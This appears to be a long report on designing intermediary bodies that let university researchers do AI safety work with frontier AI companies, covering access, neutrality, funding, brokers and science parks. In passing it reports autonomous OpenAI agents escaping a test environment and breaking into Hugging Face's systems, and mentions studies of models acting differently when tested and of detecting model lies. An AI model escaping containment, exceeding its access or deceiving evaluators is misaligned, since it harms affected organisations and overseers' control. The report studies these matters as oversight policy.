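# Intermediary institutions between universities and AI companies in safety research: how to design, run and judge them

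## What these intermediaries are and why they are built

An intermediary between universities and AI companies is an organisation that makes joint research between them possible without belonging to either. The company partners are mainly frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The university partners are professors, their students and their research groups. The intermediaries include a grant fund, a US government consortium with hundreds of members, shared offices in London and Berkeley, and a non-profit that tests models. Almost all date from 2020 or later.

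AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal field to the mid-2010s, when the main problem was alignment, or getting a system to behave as people intend. Much of the work now consists of safety evaluations, which *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes as tests of a system's behaviour and capabilities on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological misuse.

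### Who holds what

Companies have the models, including unreleased ones, as well as the computing power, the records of how millions of people use the products, and much of the money. Outsiders see what a company chooses to show them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), many independent testers work through the public programming interface (API) that ordinary customers use, or through a short window of access that rarely opens more than a few weeks before launch. Access to a model's internals, its training data or the company's own test results remains "highly limited".

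Companies also hold most of the incident records. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that even this incident did not trigger California's reporting law. The law covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so it did not apply to these agents, which were being evaluated.

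Universities have independence, students, freedom to publish and a range of disciplines that no AI company employs in full. They also have ethics boards. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, interviewees outside universities described the lack of formal ethics review as an obstacle to any study with human subjects. A manager at one non-profit got round this by paying for student fellowships at universities, which is a small intermediary arrangement. The same manager distrusted evidence from companies because they have a business reason to make their models look robust.

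The survey respondents' praise for academic neutrality is not strong evidence of it, since about 71% of them worked in academia and few were industry researchers. One interviewee said people in AI safety have the opposite prejudice, thinking that little of the good research has come from traditional academia.

Independence is also of little use without funding. One interviewee estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had a fully developed proposal for a study of how people work with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000, but could not run the study after losing a major grant.

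How much a researcher loses by working outside the company depends on the research question. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, which they call probes, to audit a model. They varied each probe's size, its access to the model's internals and the number of queries it could make.

- For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger probe helped more than a deeper view.
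- For catching a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, the deeper view was decisive.
- For detecting lies by language models, getting inside the model at all made the crucial difference, and going further in added little.

The fairness and manipulation tests used tiny models built for the purpose, and the lie detection test used four models whose weights anyone can download, so the results can't establish exact exchange rates for a frontier model. They do suggest that a university with a decent budget can do some useful audits from outside, while other audits require the company to grant access.

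### Why a professor and a company struggle to make a deal

A professor of computer science might want to know at what point in training a language model starts to behave differently when it recognises a test. The public API offers only the finished model. She would need copies saved at intervals during training, a way to read their internal activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers), some information about the training data, and enough time for a doctoral student to analyse it all.

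The company has never heard of her, and it has real reasons to say no. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets them out. An outsider can work out details of a model's architecture even from the probabilities it assigns to its next words. Leaked findings about dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards could help an attacker. An assessor who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Someone inside the company also has to supervise the visitor, and the people with the right experience are usually busy.

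Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries (temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, a dedicated liaison) can deal with most of this. They are probably right, although they argue by analogy and have not tried the safeguards on a frontier model. But each safeguard takes staff time to set up, and a company that might do that work once for twenty research groups has little reason to do it for the professor's alone.

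Time is also a problem. A doctorate takes years, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators typically get only days with a model. Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If the company says yes anyway, it will want a confidentiality agreement, a fixed list of questions and probably a redaction right, which would let it remove defined kinds of information from the student's report but not block the report. It may also ask to approve the manuscript. The university may then refuse, because the student needs a thesis that examiners can read, and because a paper the company has approved line by line loses the independence that made a university study worth having.

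The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach suggests what terms AI companies offer outside researchers. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. OpenAI granted these terms after a serious public incident, when it had strong reason to appear open, so a professor seeking access for ordinary research should expect less.

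An intermediary can negotiate one set of terms for many projects, screen the researchers, and run a secure room or grant scheme that no single professor could justify. Bo and colleagues propose non-profits for this role, as "neutral intermediaries" that keep commercial influence away from the research while preserving access to company resources. They make this recommendation at the end of an interview study, which did not test whether such bodies stay neutral.

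Another, less flattering reason to found an intermediary is to let the industry regulate itself. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The plans reportedly include rules for reporting incidents and a scheme for accrediting auditors (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 2026, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information).

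One person in that summary, who had worked with an earlier industry body, doubted that the new one would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about risk by setting up another organisation. The planned authority would write standards, so it is not an intermediary for joint research. But a body that accredits auditors could well decide which academics get access to AI companies.

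### Neutrality, capture and the four forms

Any intermediary can call itself neutral, so the word needs a definition that someone can check. An intermediary is neutral if no side acting alone can set its agenda, block a publication or close it. A "side" is a group with a common interest: the companies together, the universities, the philanthropic funders or a government.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, fails this test. A member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, which in practice shuts out universities. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each of six member companies. No one company controls the Forum, but the companies together can set its agenda. The Forum openly describes itself as "industry-supported". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*,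 calls it a third-party intermediary, but he means one between rival companies.

Capture happens when a body that should serve all parties impartially is steered, openly or by habit, toward the interests of one. A body can pass the neutrality test, which concerns the powers each side holds, and still favour one party in what it does, for instance if its staff avoid awkward topics to stay on good terms with a company. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues noted a concern that the government safety institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Universities, philanthropic funders and governments can capture a body too.

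An intermediary can also lose its independence from one side by accident. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, first administered the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research on AI companies' products. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an association of AI companies, has managed the fund directly since then. There is no sign that this has biased the grants, but the fund no longer has an outside administrator to guard against bias.

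Intermediaries come in four basic forms. A shared site puts researchers from different organisations in one place. It may be a science park, which is managed and usually tied to a university, or a research hub, which is a smaller shared office. Hubs are the usual kind in AI safety. A consortium is a membership body whose members share the costs, decisions and results of a research programme. A shared research fund collects money from several donors, and an administrator gives it out as grants. A broker arranges exchanges, such as access to data or models, between parties that do not deal with each other directly.

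The forms are not interchangeable. The professor with the training study might meet useful people at a hub, and a fund could pay her student, but she would still need a broker to get the saved copies of the model.

### The main bodies

Few of the existing bodies fit one form perfectly, so the table gives the closest.

| Body | Form | Who founded it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Consortium of companies only | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta joined later | Industry |
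| AI Safety Fund | Shared fund | The Forum's four founding companies and philanthropic partners, 2023 | The four companies, the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn |
| US AI Safety Institute Consortium, since May 2026 the NIST AI Consortium | Consortium | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, 2023 | The US government; members contribute expertise, products, data or models |
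| MLCommons | Consortium | Companies and academics behind the MLPerf speed tests, 2020 | Mainly member companies |
| Partnership on AI | Closest to a consortium | Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, 2016 | Companies and philanthropic funders |
| UK Alignment Project | Shared fund | The UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | The UK government, with company, philanthropic and foreign government partners |
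| METR | Closest to a broker, though it tests models itself | Beth Barnes | Mainly philanthropic donors |
| London Initiative for Safe AI; Constellation in Berkeley | Shared sites (research hubs) | People and non-profits in the AI safety field | Mainly philanthropic funders |

Company money appears in most rows. Universities hardly appear in the last column at all, except as members that contribute expertise.

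The sums can be modest. The Frontier Model Forum reported operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year, about enough to pay for ten studies like the one the interviewee had to drop.

A body's size is a poor guide to what it can offer a researcher. The US consortium had more than 290 member organisations by March 2026, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). NIST's published membership list includes Anthropic, Apple, Baylor College of Medicine and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company. NIST (2026) invites any organisation with relevant technical capabilities to apply, and each member signs a research agreement. But the six planned areas of work in NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* cover such things as evaluation methods, draft standards and documentation templates. None of them offers access to unreleased models, so the professor's university could join the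 consortium without bringing her any closer to her data.

### The order of decisions

A founder should first ask whether the research needs a new body. A study that runs on a downloadable model or through a public API may not need one, and sometimes an existing organisation can host the work. If a new body is justified, its form should depend on what the researchers lack, whether that is contact with each other, an agreed programme, money or access.

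The next thing to settle is what the researchers will be able to see, in how much detail and for how long. Publication terms come after that, because nobody can sensibly define what must stay secret before knowing what the researchers will see.

Funding and governance come next. Starting with funding is risky, though a founder with a willing donor will be tempted to do it, because a funder who is already paying while the publication rules are still open has a lot of say over them. The founder should also settle, before the first project starts, what would count as evidence of capture and who will look for it, because agreeing on that is much harder in the middle of a dispute.

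## Deciding whether a third body is needed

A professor who wants copies of a model from partway through its training may lack a contact at the company, a way to prove she can keep a secret, or a project big enough to justify the lawyers' time. Or the company may not want anyone to do the study. An intermediary can help with contacts, vetting and legal costs, but it can't make a company agree to a study it doesn't want done.

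So a founder needs to know which of these problems is stopping the research. Scholars of innovation have studied intermediaries for decades, mostly with new products and economic growth in mind, so their work is more useful for deciding what to check than for predicting what will happen in AI safety.

### The triple helix

The best-known model of relations between universities, industry and government is the triple helix. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff (2000), in *The dynamics of innovation*, distinguish three arrangements. In the first, the state contains universities and industry and directs the relations between them, as in the Soviet Union. In the second, the three are separate, with strong borders between them. In the third, which gives the model its name, the three overlap, each takes on some of the others' work, and hybrid organisations form where they meet. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff thought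 that most countries were trying to reach some form of this third arrangement.

An institution that takes on another's role also keeps its own. A university still teaches but also patents inventions and starts companies, while a government still makes rules but also provides venture capital. Cai and Etzkowitz (2020), in *Theorizing the Triple Helix model*, trace the venture capital firm to such an overlap of roles. In early twentieth-century New England, Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, persuaded business and political leaders to build a plan for the region's declining economy around companies founded by academics.

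The three spheres already overlap a lot in AI safety. AI companies publish safety research, and the UK government tests AI models. Under the three-sphere model, a useful first check is therefore whether someone in one of the spheres has already taken on the role that seems to be missing.

The triple helix began as a description of regions that had done well up to the 1990s, and critics object that governments then adopted it as a recipe for success elsewhere. Overlap between universities, industry and government in successful regions is weak evidence that creating such overlap brings success, because unsuccessful regions may have had it too. Other critics complain that the concept gives little guidance in particular cases because it fits every situation.

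Cai and Etzkowitz accept that the triple helix model is prescriptive and consider this a strength. They reject social science that describes the world without proposing a direction for it. They base the model's validity mainly on what it tries to explain, such as the spread of entrepreneurial universities to countries with very different academic traditions. They also concede that a purely balanced triple helix hardly exists, and that the model's explanatory power could improve.

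This is a candid reply, especially as Etzkowitz is defending a model he helped to invent, but it doesn't meet the objection, because the spread of a practice shows only that people like it, not that it works. AI safety has a particular reason for caution, since much of a university's value to safety research comes from its independence from the companies. A university that starts to earn money from a company's products takes on a new role at the expense of that independence.

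In their review, Cai and Etzkowitz argue that somebody whom all the main parties respect has to bring them together. In New York in the 1990s, the person or group that first did this handed the job to an organisation without the same standing, and the effort faded. This is a single case, told by the model's supporters. But a founder can easily check this in their own case by asking whether senior people from at least two companies and several universities would come to a first meeting. If they wouldn't, setting up a formal organisation is unlikely to change their minds.

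### What the body would do

Howells (2006), in *Intermediation and the role of intermediaries in innovation*, reviewed the research on intermediaries and tried out a list of their functions on British cases. He used the term broadly, for any organisation that acts as an agent or broker between two or more parties in some part of the innovation process. The table simplifies his ten functions. The examples and the verdicts in the last column apply them to AI safety and are not his.

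| Function | What it could mean in AI safety | Needed from an intermediary? |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight and diagnosis | Working out which questions matter and what each side lacks | Partly; researchers and funders do much of it already |
| Scanning and filtering information | Finding research groups and vetting them | Yes |
| Combining knowledge | Applying a psychologist's methods to a company's usage records | Partly; the research groups can often do it |
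| Gatekeeping and brokering | Matching groups with companies and negotiating contracts | Yes |
| Testing and validation | Running evaluations, or providing a secure place for them | Yes |
| Accreditation and standards | Agreeing how to run and report a test, and who is competent to do it | Yes |
| Regulation and arbitration | Settling a dispute over what a company may cut from a report | Partly; arbitration only |
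| Protecting results | Managing patents | Rarely |
| Commercialisation | Finding buyers and investors | No |
| Assessing outcomes | Checking whether the research changed anything | Partly; someone else should assess the body itself |

AI safety thus needs five services: matching, vetting, contracts, testing and standards. They needn't all come from one body, and combining some of them creates conflicts of interest. An organisation that depends on a company's goodwill to place other organisations' researchers there will find it awkward to publish a damning test of that company's model. An organisation that accredits evaluators shouldn't also compete with them for work.

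Existing bodies already perform some of these functions. Government institutes and specialist non-profits test models, and the US consortium run by NIST plans to produce draft standards. Vetting, matching and contracts for ordinary university groups seem to be the larger gap. A founder who wants to fill it should be able to name the function, who needs it, and why no existing body could take it on.

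### Answering to two sides

An intermediary that both sides use may still be accountable to only one of them. The theory of boundary organisations addresses this problem. It comes from environmental policy, where officials want usable answers and scientists want to protect their standards. *Report of the workshop on boundary organizations in environmental policy and science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes bodies that work between politics and science, take their incentives from both and produce something for both.

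Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, connects these bodies with boundary objects, which two groups can each use for their own purposes without agreeing on everything about them. A standard protocol for examining a model could be one. The professor could use it as a research method that her examiners can assess, and the company's security staff could use it as a list of what a visitor may access. The same project could then produce a thesis chapter for the university and a list of faults for the company.

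An intermediary body needs to be accountable separately to the universities and to the companies. If the companies can dismiss the director and the universities can only send comments, the companies control it.

How well such bodies work is less certain. Guston and colleagues offered the benefit as a hypothesis, and their report describes its five cases as "candidate" boundary organisations. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010), a later working paper on international agricultural research, singles out three arrangements as especially important: who takes part, how the work is governed, and which boundary objects people use. Guston co-wrote that paper too, so it is more a development of the theory by the same school than an independent test.

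The conflict was sharper in open-source software. Volunteer programmers wanted anyone to be able to use and change their code, while the firms interested in it defended proprietary software. In *Boundary Organizations*, O'Mahony and Bechky (2008) interviewed and observed people in four open-source projects to find out how the two sides came to cooperate. The projects and the firms still had divergent interests, but they found some they shared, and the projects designed separate organisations to pursue them.

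According to O'Mahony and Bechky, these organisations helped the two sides manage governance, membership, ownership and control over production. An AI safety body would likewise have to settle who makes decisions, who can join, who owns the data and results, and who controls the research. The firms had practical reasons to want a formal counterpart. *The Rise and Evolution of the Open Source Software Foundation* lists their worries about patents, the origin of the code and the risk of lawsuits, which a loose group of volunteers could hardly settle. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit formed in 1999 around the Apache project, is one of the paper's examples.

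The parallel with AI safety is encouraging but limited. The programmers already had code that the firms wanted, so they could design the body themselves and bargain from a strong position. University groups, by contrast, mostly want something that the companies have. They can offer expertise and credibility in return, but a company can also hire its own experts. Open-source code is public, so the foundations never had to arrange access to confidential material. Also, a study of four projects that achieved cooperation can't show how often such attempts fail.

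### Brokers who join and brokers who separate

An intermediary also has its own interests. The sociologist Georg Simmel called a third party who benefits from the relations between two others the *tertius gaudens*, or the third who rejoices. Cai and Etzkowitz count this idea among the sources of the triple helix model, in which the third party is supposed to bring innovation as well as profit.

Ronald Burt built a theory of competition on the same figure in his 1992 book *Structural Holes*. A structural hole is a gap between people who don't deal with each other. Until the gap closes, someone with contacts on both sides hears things early, decides what to pass on, and can play one side off against the other.

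David Obstfeld described the opposite type, the *tertius iungens* or third who joins, in a 2005 study of a car manufacturer's engineering division. This person introduces people who don't know each other and helps those already in contact work together in new ways. Obstfeld found that people with this inclination were more involved in innovation. His subjects all worked for one firm, though, and their livelihoods did not depend on keeping colleagues apart.

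The two kinds of broker act differently once the parties can deal directly. Suppose the professor has finished one project through a broker, and the company trusts her and wants another. A broker that profits from the gap between them has reason to insist that all contact go through its office, withhold the names of useful people, or write an exclusivity clause into the contract. A broker that joins people lets the two sign their own agreement and moves on to a research group that nobody at the company knows. It can go on providing anything they still need, such as a secure room.

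A founder can encourage the better behaviour by letting participants contract directly with each other after a first project, and by not making the broker's income depend on a fee for every match. Such a fee rewards the broker for staying between the participants. Without it, the broker needs another source of money to pay for introductions that lead to work it isn't involved in.

A broker sometimes has good reason to keep the parties apart. It may prevent a company from choosing its own examiner, or stop one company's secrets from reaching another. *Open data partnerships between firms and universities* (Perkmann and Schildt, 2015) found that the Structural Genomics Consortium let firms disclose research problems while limiting the benefit to competitors. The test is whether the separation protects the research and the participants or only the broker's position. If the broker can't say what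 would go wrong without it, the parties should deal with each other directly.

### An office inside a company

A company can sometimes build its own link to universities. In *The wisdom of the intermediary*, Frølund and Ziethen (2016) followed the university relations office of a large, unnamed technology company. The company started its university relations programme in 2001, and by the time of the study it covered seven universities in the United States, Germany, China and Denmark.

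Each university had a relations manager on site, who looked after existing projects and developed new ones, and an account manager at the company. Senior people from the company and the university sat on a local steering committee. The local committees sat under a global committee of the company's chief technology officer, the technology heads of its divisions and the director of the office. The office was part of the company's research and development division, and its main task was to keep the university projects in line with the company's strategy.

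From 2013 onward the researchers observed the staff at work and carried out 23 long interviews. They describe three roles.

- The power promoter uses money and authority to get a project moving. The office's first director said that anyone in his position needed a budget and power, or an idea from outside would fail. In one project, university and company people got on well but nobody knew how much the company's division could commit. An intermediary with a budget ended the uncertainty by deciding what they would do.
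- The diplomat looks for a compromise. At a workshop on new projects, held after too few of the previous year's ideas had led anywhere, company people kept asking what they would get out of a proposal. A relations manager responded by asking one of them whether a professor's idea would fit what he wanted to do.
- The creative integrator helps each side look at the problem from the other's position and tries to find an option that neither had proposed. The staff member who did this best was blunt, and told professors to their faces when he thought they had misunderstood a problem.

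Frølund and Ziethen argue that good intermediaries switch between these roles as the situation demands. They say their gut feeling is that many intermediaries only have the power to act as diplomats, which leads to too many compromises. Their study doesn't measure whether any role led to better research. They had also grown close to their subjects. They helped plan the office's annual conference and were developing a book proposal with the office.

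In one of their stories, a manager had to give an outside partner a figure for what a project could achieve. The company's engineer thought five was possible, the salesman said twenty, and after much consultation they settled on fifteen. The researchers treat this as a successful compromise, but it was three times the engineer's estimate. A broker can reasonably seek a compromise over a deadline or the length of a visit, but nobody should settle a model's failure rate that way.

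The case shows that a company can connect with universities without a third body if it has people with time for the job, some authority inside the company and a presence at the university. But the company owned the office and set its strategy, so the arrangement would fail the neutrality test. It could suit research in which the company and the professor want the same answer, but would be poorly suited to investigating whether the company's model is safe to release.

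### Counting the contracts

The simplest economic case for an intermediary is that it reduces the number of agreements. Suppose 30 university groups each work with the same 6 companies. Without an intermediary, they need 30 × 6 = 180 agreements. If each group and each company instead signs one agreement with an intermediary, they need only 30 + 6 = 36.

Suppose each agreement costs $15,000 in legal and staff time, counting both sides, and lasts three years. That is $5,000 a year, so the 144 agreements would have cost $720,000 a year. The hub saves money if it costs less than that to run. At $600,000 a year, enough for a small staff and an office, it saves the participants $120,000 a year.

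In general, with *u* university groups, *f* companies, a yearly cost *c* per agreement and a yearly cost *H* for the hub, the hub saves money when

*c* × (*uf* − *u* − *f*) > *H*.

For a hub that costs $600,000, the break-even price is about $4,170 a year per agreement, or $12,500 over the three years.

Whether a hub reduces the number of agreements depends heavily on the number of companies. With a single company, a hub adds an agreement. The programme that Frølund and Ziethen studied had seven universities, so it would have needed eight agreements with a hub instead of seven. With two companies and five groups, a hub saves three agreements, or $15,000 a year at the same price.

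The figure of 180 also overstates the case for the hub, because few groups would want to work with all six companies. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the hub's running cost at $600,000.

| Situation | Yearly cost of direct agreements | Yearly cost with the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Every group works with all six companies | $900,000 | $780,000 |
| Each group works with only two companies | $300,000 | $780,000 |
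| All six companies, but agreements with the hub cost twice as much | $900,000 | $960,000 |
| All six companies, and a standard contract cuts every agreement to $1,000 a year | $180,000 | $636,000 |

At the original prices, the hub pays for itself only if the participants would otherwise sign at least 156 of the 180 possible agreements. The average group would have to sign with more than five companies, which is hard to imagine. But the doubled price is quite plausible, because an agreement covering many future projects takes longer to negotiate than one for a single study.

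Saving on paperwork is therefore a weak reason to found a hub. The stronger reason is that most of the direct agreements would never happen. Suppose each of the 30 groups works with two companies, and none of these 60 collaborations would exist without the hub. The hub then costs $13,000 a year per collaboration, much less than the $300,000 study that one researcher had to drop. If 50 of the 60 would have happened anyway, it costs $78,000 a year for each new one, less whatever the participants save on contracts.

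Whether a hub is worth creating depends on how many collaborations it would add. No formula gives that number, but a founder can estimate it roughly by asking research groups which companies they approached in the past two years, what they asked for, and why each attempt failed. Many failures over contract terms or vetting would support the case for a hub. If hardly any groups have tried, helping a few to try first would be cheaper.

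### When to do without a third body

In several situations a founder should leave the new organisation unbuilt.

- **The research doesn't need a company's cooperation.** If researchers using a downloadable model or a public API lack only computing power or money for queries, a grant solves the problem.
- **Only one company is involved.** A direct contract is simpler, and for a series of projects the company can appoint its own liaison staff. The exception is research that could embarrass the company, where an outsider may need to choose the researchers and protect their right to publish.
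- **An existing body can add the service.** A government institute that already has a secure room, or a foundation that already gives out research grants, may need only another member of staff. The founder should check whether that body answers to one side before handing it the work.
- **The obstacle is the wording of contracts.** Universities and companies can agree on a template and fill in the details for each project. A template can't vet anyone or supervise a visit, but it costs nothing to run once the lawyers have finished.
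- **The need is temporary.** A single incident may call for a panel that reports and disbands. The narrow terms of the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach were a serious weakness, but a permanent organisation would have had the same weakness if it had accepted them.
- **The parties already trust each other.** Two groups with a good working relationship gain little from a broker, except where separation protects the independence of the result.
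- **The company doesn't want the research done.** An intermediary can reduce the cost and risk of saying yes. If the company fears the findings themselves, the researchers need a law that requires access, or a customer, investor or government that can insist on it. A new body without that backing would spend its money on negotiations and might give the company a respectable place to send requests it never intends to grant.

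## Bringing researchers together: science parks and research hubs

If research groups and AI companies hardly know each other, the obvious remedy is to put them in the same place. Universities and governments have done this with technology firms since the early 1950s, when Stanford Research Park opened. Europe now has more than 400 science parks and North America about 300 (Albahari, Barge-Gil and colleagues, *The effect of science and technology parks on tenant firms*, 2022). Park managers are meant to help technology firms start and grow.

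Founders expect several benefits from a shared site. A professor who wants copies of a half-trained model might meet a company engineer at lunch who knows which copies the company kept and whom to ask for them. Tenants can share a secure room or a computing cluster that none of them could afford alone. Hiring gets easier because a company can watch a doctoral student work for a year before offering her a job. A good site manager also knows what each tenant needs and introduces those who could help each other.

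Tenants seem to value both being close to their neighbours and the park's management. In interviews for *Perceptual measures of science parks*, 51 firms on Dutch parks linked the benefits they perceived to both. But these firms had chosen to be there, so their opinion is weak evidence that the park helped them.

### Do firms on science parks do better?

The usual test compares firms on a park with similar firms elsewhere. Siegel, Westhead and Wright (2003), in *Assessing the impact of university science parks on research productivity*, compared 89 British firms on parks with 88 off them. They measured how many new products, patents and copyrights each firm produced relative to its research spending and its number of scientists and engineers. Park firms were slightly more productive. They also had more patents, but that advantage was quite small once the researchers adjusted for the possibility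 that parks attract a different sort of firm.

The same three researchers called the returns to a park location "negligible" in a review of British evidence, *Science Parks and the Performance of New Technology-Based Firms* (2003). They suspected that imprecise estimates or differences between types of park might be masking an effect. In *The Contribution of Science Parks*, Lecluyse, Knockaert and Spithoven reviewed 175 articles published between 1988 and 2018 and found that scholars still disagreed. Some thought that parks helped regional or national innovation, while others thought that all but a few outstanding parks contributed little.

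Albahari and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by collecting 148 estimates of a park's effect on its tenants from 38 studies. Of these, 92 (62%) were positive and statistically significant, and only 3 were significantly negative. Sample size made the clearest difference. Studies with fewer than 50 park firms were less likely than not to find a significant benefit, while those with more than 800 had a better than 80% chance. The median study had only 134. They conclude that many of the disappointing results came from studies too small to detect an effect.

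This is probably right, because if parks did nothing, chance would produce roughly as many negative results as positive ones. But a large sample can detect a tiny benefit as well as a big one, so a founder can't judge from the count whether the benefit is worth the rent. The estimates also overlap, since at least five of the papers in the review use the same sample of 134 Swedish park firms and 139 others.

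Selection is the more serious problem. Park managers admit firms that look viable and likely to grow, so their tenants would probably have done better than average anyway. A firm interested in academic science may choose a park near a university, but would have worked with professors wherever it was. Researchers can control for a firm's size, age and industry, but its interest in science is hard to measure.

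Governments also tend to build parks in promising places, so firms there might have done well anyway. *Place-based policies, firm productivity and displacement effects* (Koster, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by using differences in when and where science parks opened in Shenzhen. The published version found higher productivity and wages on the parks, according to Albahari and colleagues. But the study covered manufacturing firms, and its results may not apply to safety researchers, who don't need better supply chains.

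Oddly, methods designed to deal with selection were no less likely to find a benefit than ordinary comparisons. Albahari and colleagues suggest that many ordinary comparisons also contain an error that understates the benefit. If a park leads a firm to do more research, and the research leads to new products, a study that compares only firms with equal research budgets removes part of the park's effect.

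For a safety hub, sales and patents matter less than whether the tenants work together. The evidence on this is less encouraging:

- Two studies, in South Africa and Kazakhstan, found that park firms were more likely to collaborate with firms outside the park than with their neighbours.
- In Israel, park firms had little contact with local universities, though more than firms elsewhere had.
- On one British park, the site helped informal links with the university but did nothing for formal ones.
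- A Spanish study that did address selection found that a park made cooperation more likely, but had no relevant effect on the money firms earned from it.

Albahari and colleagues suggest that the results on universities may be mixed because some managers choose a park for the prestige of its address. A firm can gain that prestige without working with academics.

### How close is close enough?

A better test would assign neighbours for reasons unrelated to their research. Asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris provided such a test. From 1997, it forced laboratories to move in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, combined records of the laboratories' locations with 39,527 publications and followed the same pairs of laboratories before and after they moved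 together or apart.

Once two laboratories shared a building, they were about 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. The effect came mostly from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, such as those working in distant fields. Moving a pair apart again had no significant effect on whether they collaborated. The shared building seems to have helped mainly by introducing people, who could then keep working together from a distance.

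Before the moves, neighbouring laboratories were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as distant ones. During the moves, when asbestos determined which laboratories were neighbours, they were only 14% more likely to, and the difference was no longer significant. This is probably because the earlier neighbours had partly chosen each other, while many of the new ones were improbable partners who started from a very low rate of collaboration. A founder who counts the joint projects at a thriving hub will therefore overestimate how much the building increased collaboration.

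Catalini's laboratories were on average 170 metres apart and at most about 450, yet sharing a building still made a large difference. Roche, Oettl and Catalini found an even shorter range in *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity* (2022), a study of 251 start-ups in a large American co-working building that assigned offices at random. A start-up was more likely to adopt a web technology that a close neighbour already used. Beyond about 20 metres on the same floor, the effect was no stronger than between different floors. The exchange was greatest between start-ups that socialised but were unlike each other. Copying a neighbour's software is much easier than planning a joint study, so 20 metres is not a universal limit, but a founder should consider the layout of the building as well as the choice of city.

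Closeness also has drawbacks. At Jussieu, laboratories in the same building grew more alike in their topics and in the papers they cited. This is a danger for a university group that is supposed to ask questions a company hasn't thought of or would rather not ask. Joint work between neighbours also partly replaced other work. During the relocations, the share of a laboratory's co-author affiliations that came from other laboratories in its building rose by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share from laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by about 3.7. Catalini presents these shares as descriptive because they don't rest on the comparison of pairs, but they are a reason not to count every project between neighbours as an additional one.

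The quality of the joint work became more varied. Pairs that came together were 1.36 times as likely to produce a paper in the top quarter for citations, and some evidence suggests they produced more weak papers too. Catalini's explanation is that working with a neighbour is easy, so people try ideas they would otherwise have dropped and can put more effort into good ones.

Researchers may get some of the benefits of sharing a building without renting one. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2017), which randomly assigned scientists at one university to rooms for a 90-minute information-sharing session. Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Catalini thinks short meetings may work less well than years in one building, but they cost so little that a founder should try a few before renting space.

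### A planned park: Berlin-Adlershof

Adlershof, in south-east Berlin, shows what it takes to build a full science park deliberately. After 1945 the site housed the Academy of Sciences and its many applied research facilities. According to *Triple helix and residential development in a science and technology park* (Bellgardt, Gohlke and colleagues, 2014), the decision to move Humboldt University's science departments there was made in 1991. Computer science, mathematics, chemistry, physics, geography and psychology arrived between 1998 and 2003.

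A management company, WISTA, markets the land and promotes networks between the university and industry. A WISTA subsidiary acts as trustee for the state of Berlin, preparing and selling the public land. The planners focused first on research and business, and housing came much later, although the city had envisaged it in 1994. By 2014 builders were working on 1,300 homes on 14 hectares, partly to make the place feel like a town.

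Bellgardt and colleagues interviewed five people involved in the housing scheme to find out whether government, industry and the university had planned it as equals, as the triple helix model would suggest. They concluded that the model did not fit, and proposed one with an intermediary at the centre. The interviews suggest that sharing a site doesn't by itself lead people to make decisions together, though five interviews about housing can't establish how scientific cooperation works.

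AI safety hubs would find the university's commitment to Adlershof the hardest part to copy. Whole departments moved there, with their professors, students and laboratories, so the university couldn't quietly withdraw. The move also took twelve years from decision to completion, which is far too slow for a field where the main systems it studies change every few months. A park like Adlershof can provide the university, the companies and the trams between them, but most of the useful meetings will still depend on who shares a building, because the site covers about 480 hectares, roughly 3,800 times the area within 20 metres of a desk.

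### AI safety's hubs and fellowships

The shared sites in AI safety are much smaller, which is an advantage if closeness matters most. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has hosted Apollo Research, among others. In Berkeley, the non-profit Constellation runs a research centre with visitor programmes, and the research non-profit FAR.AI runs the co-working space FAR.Labs.

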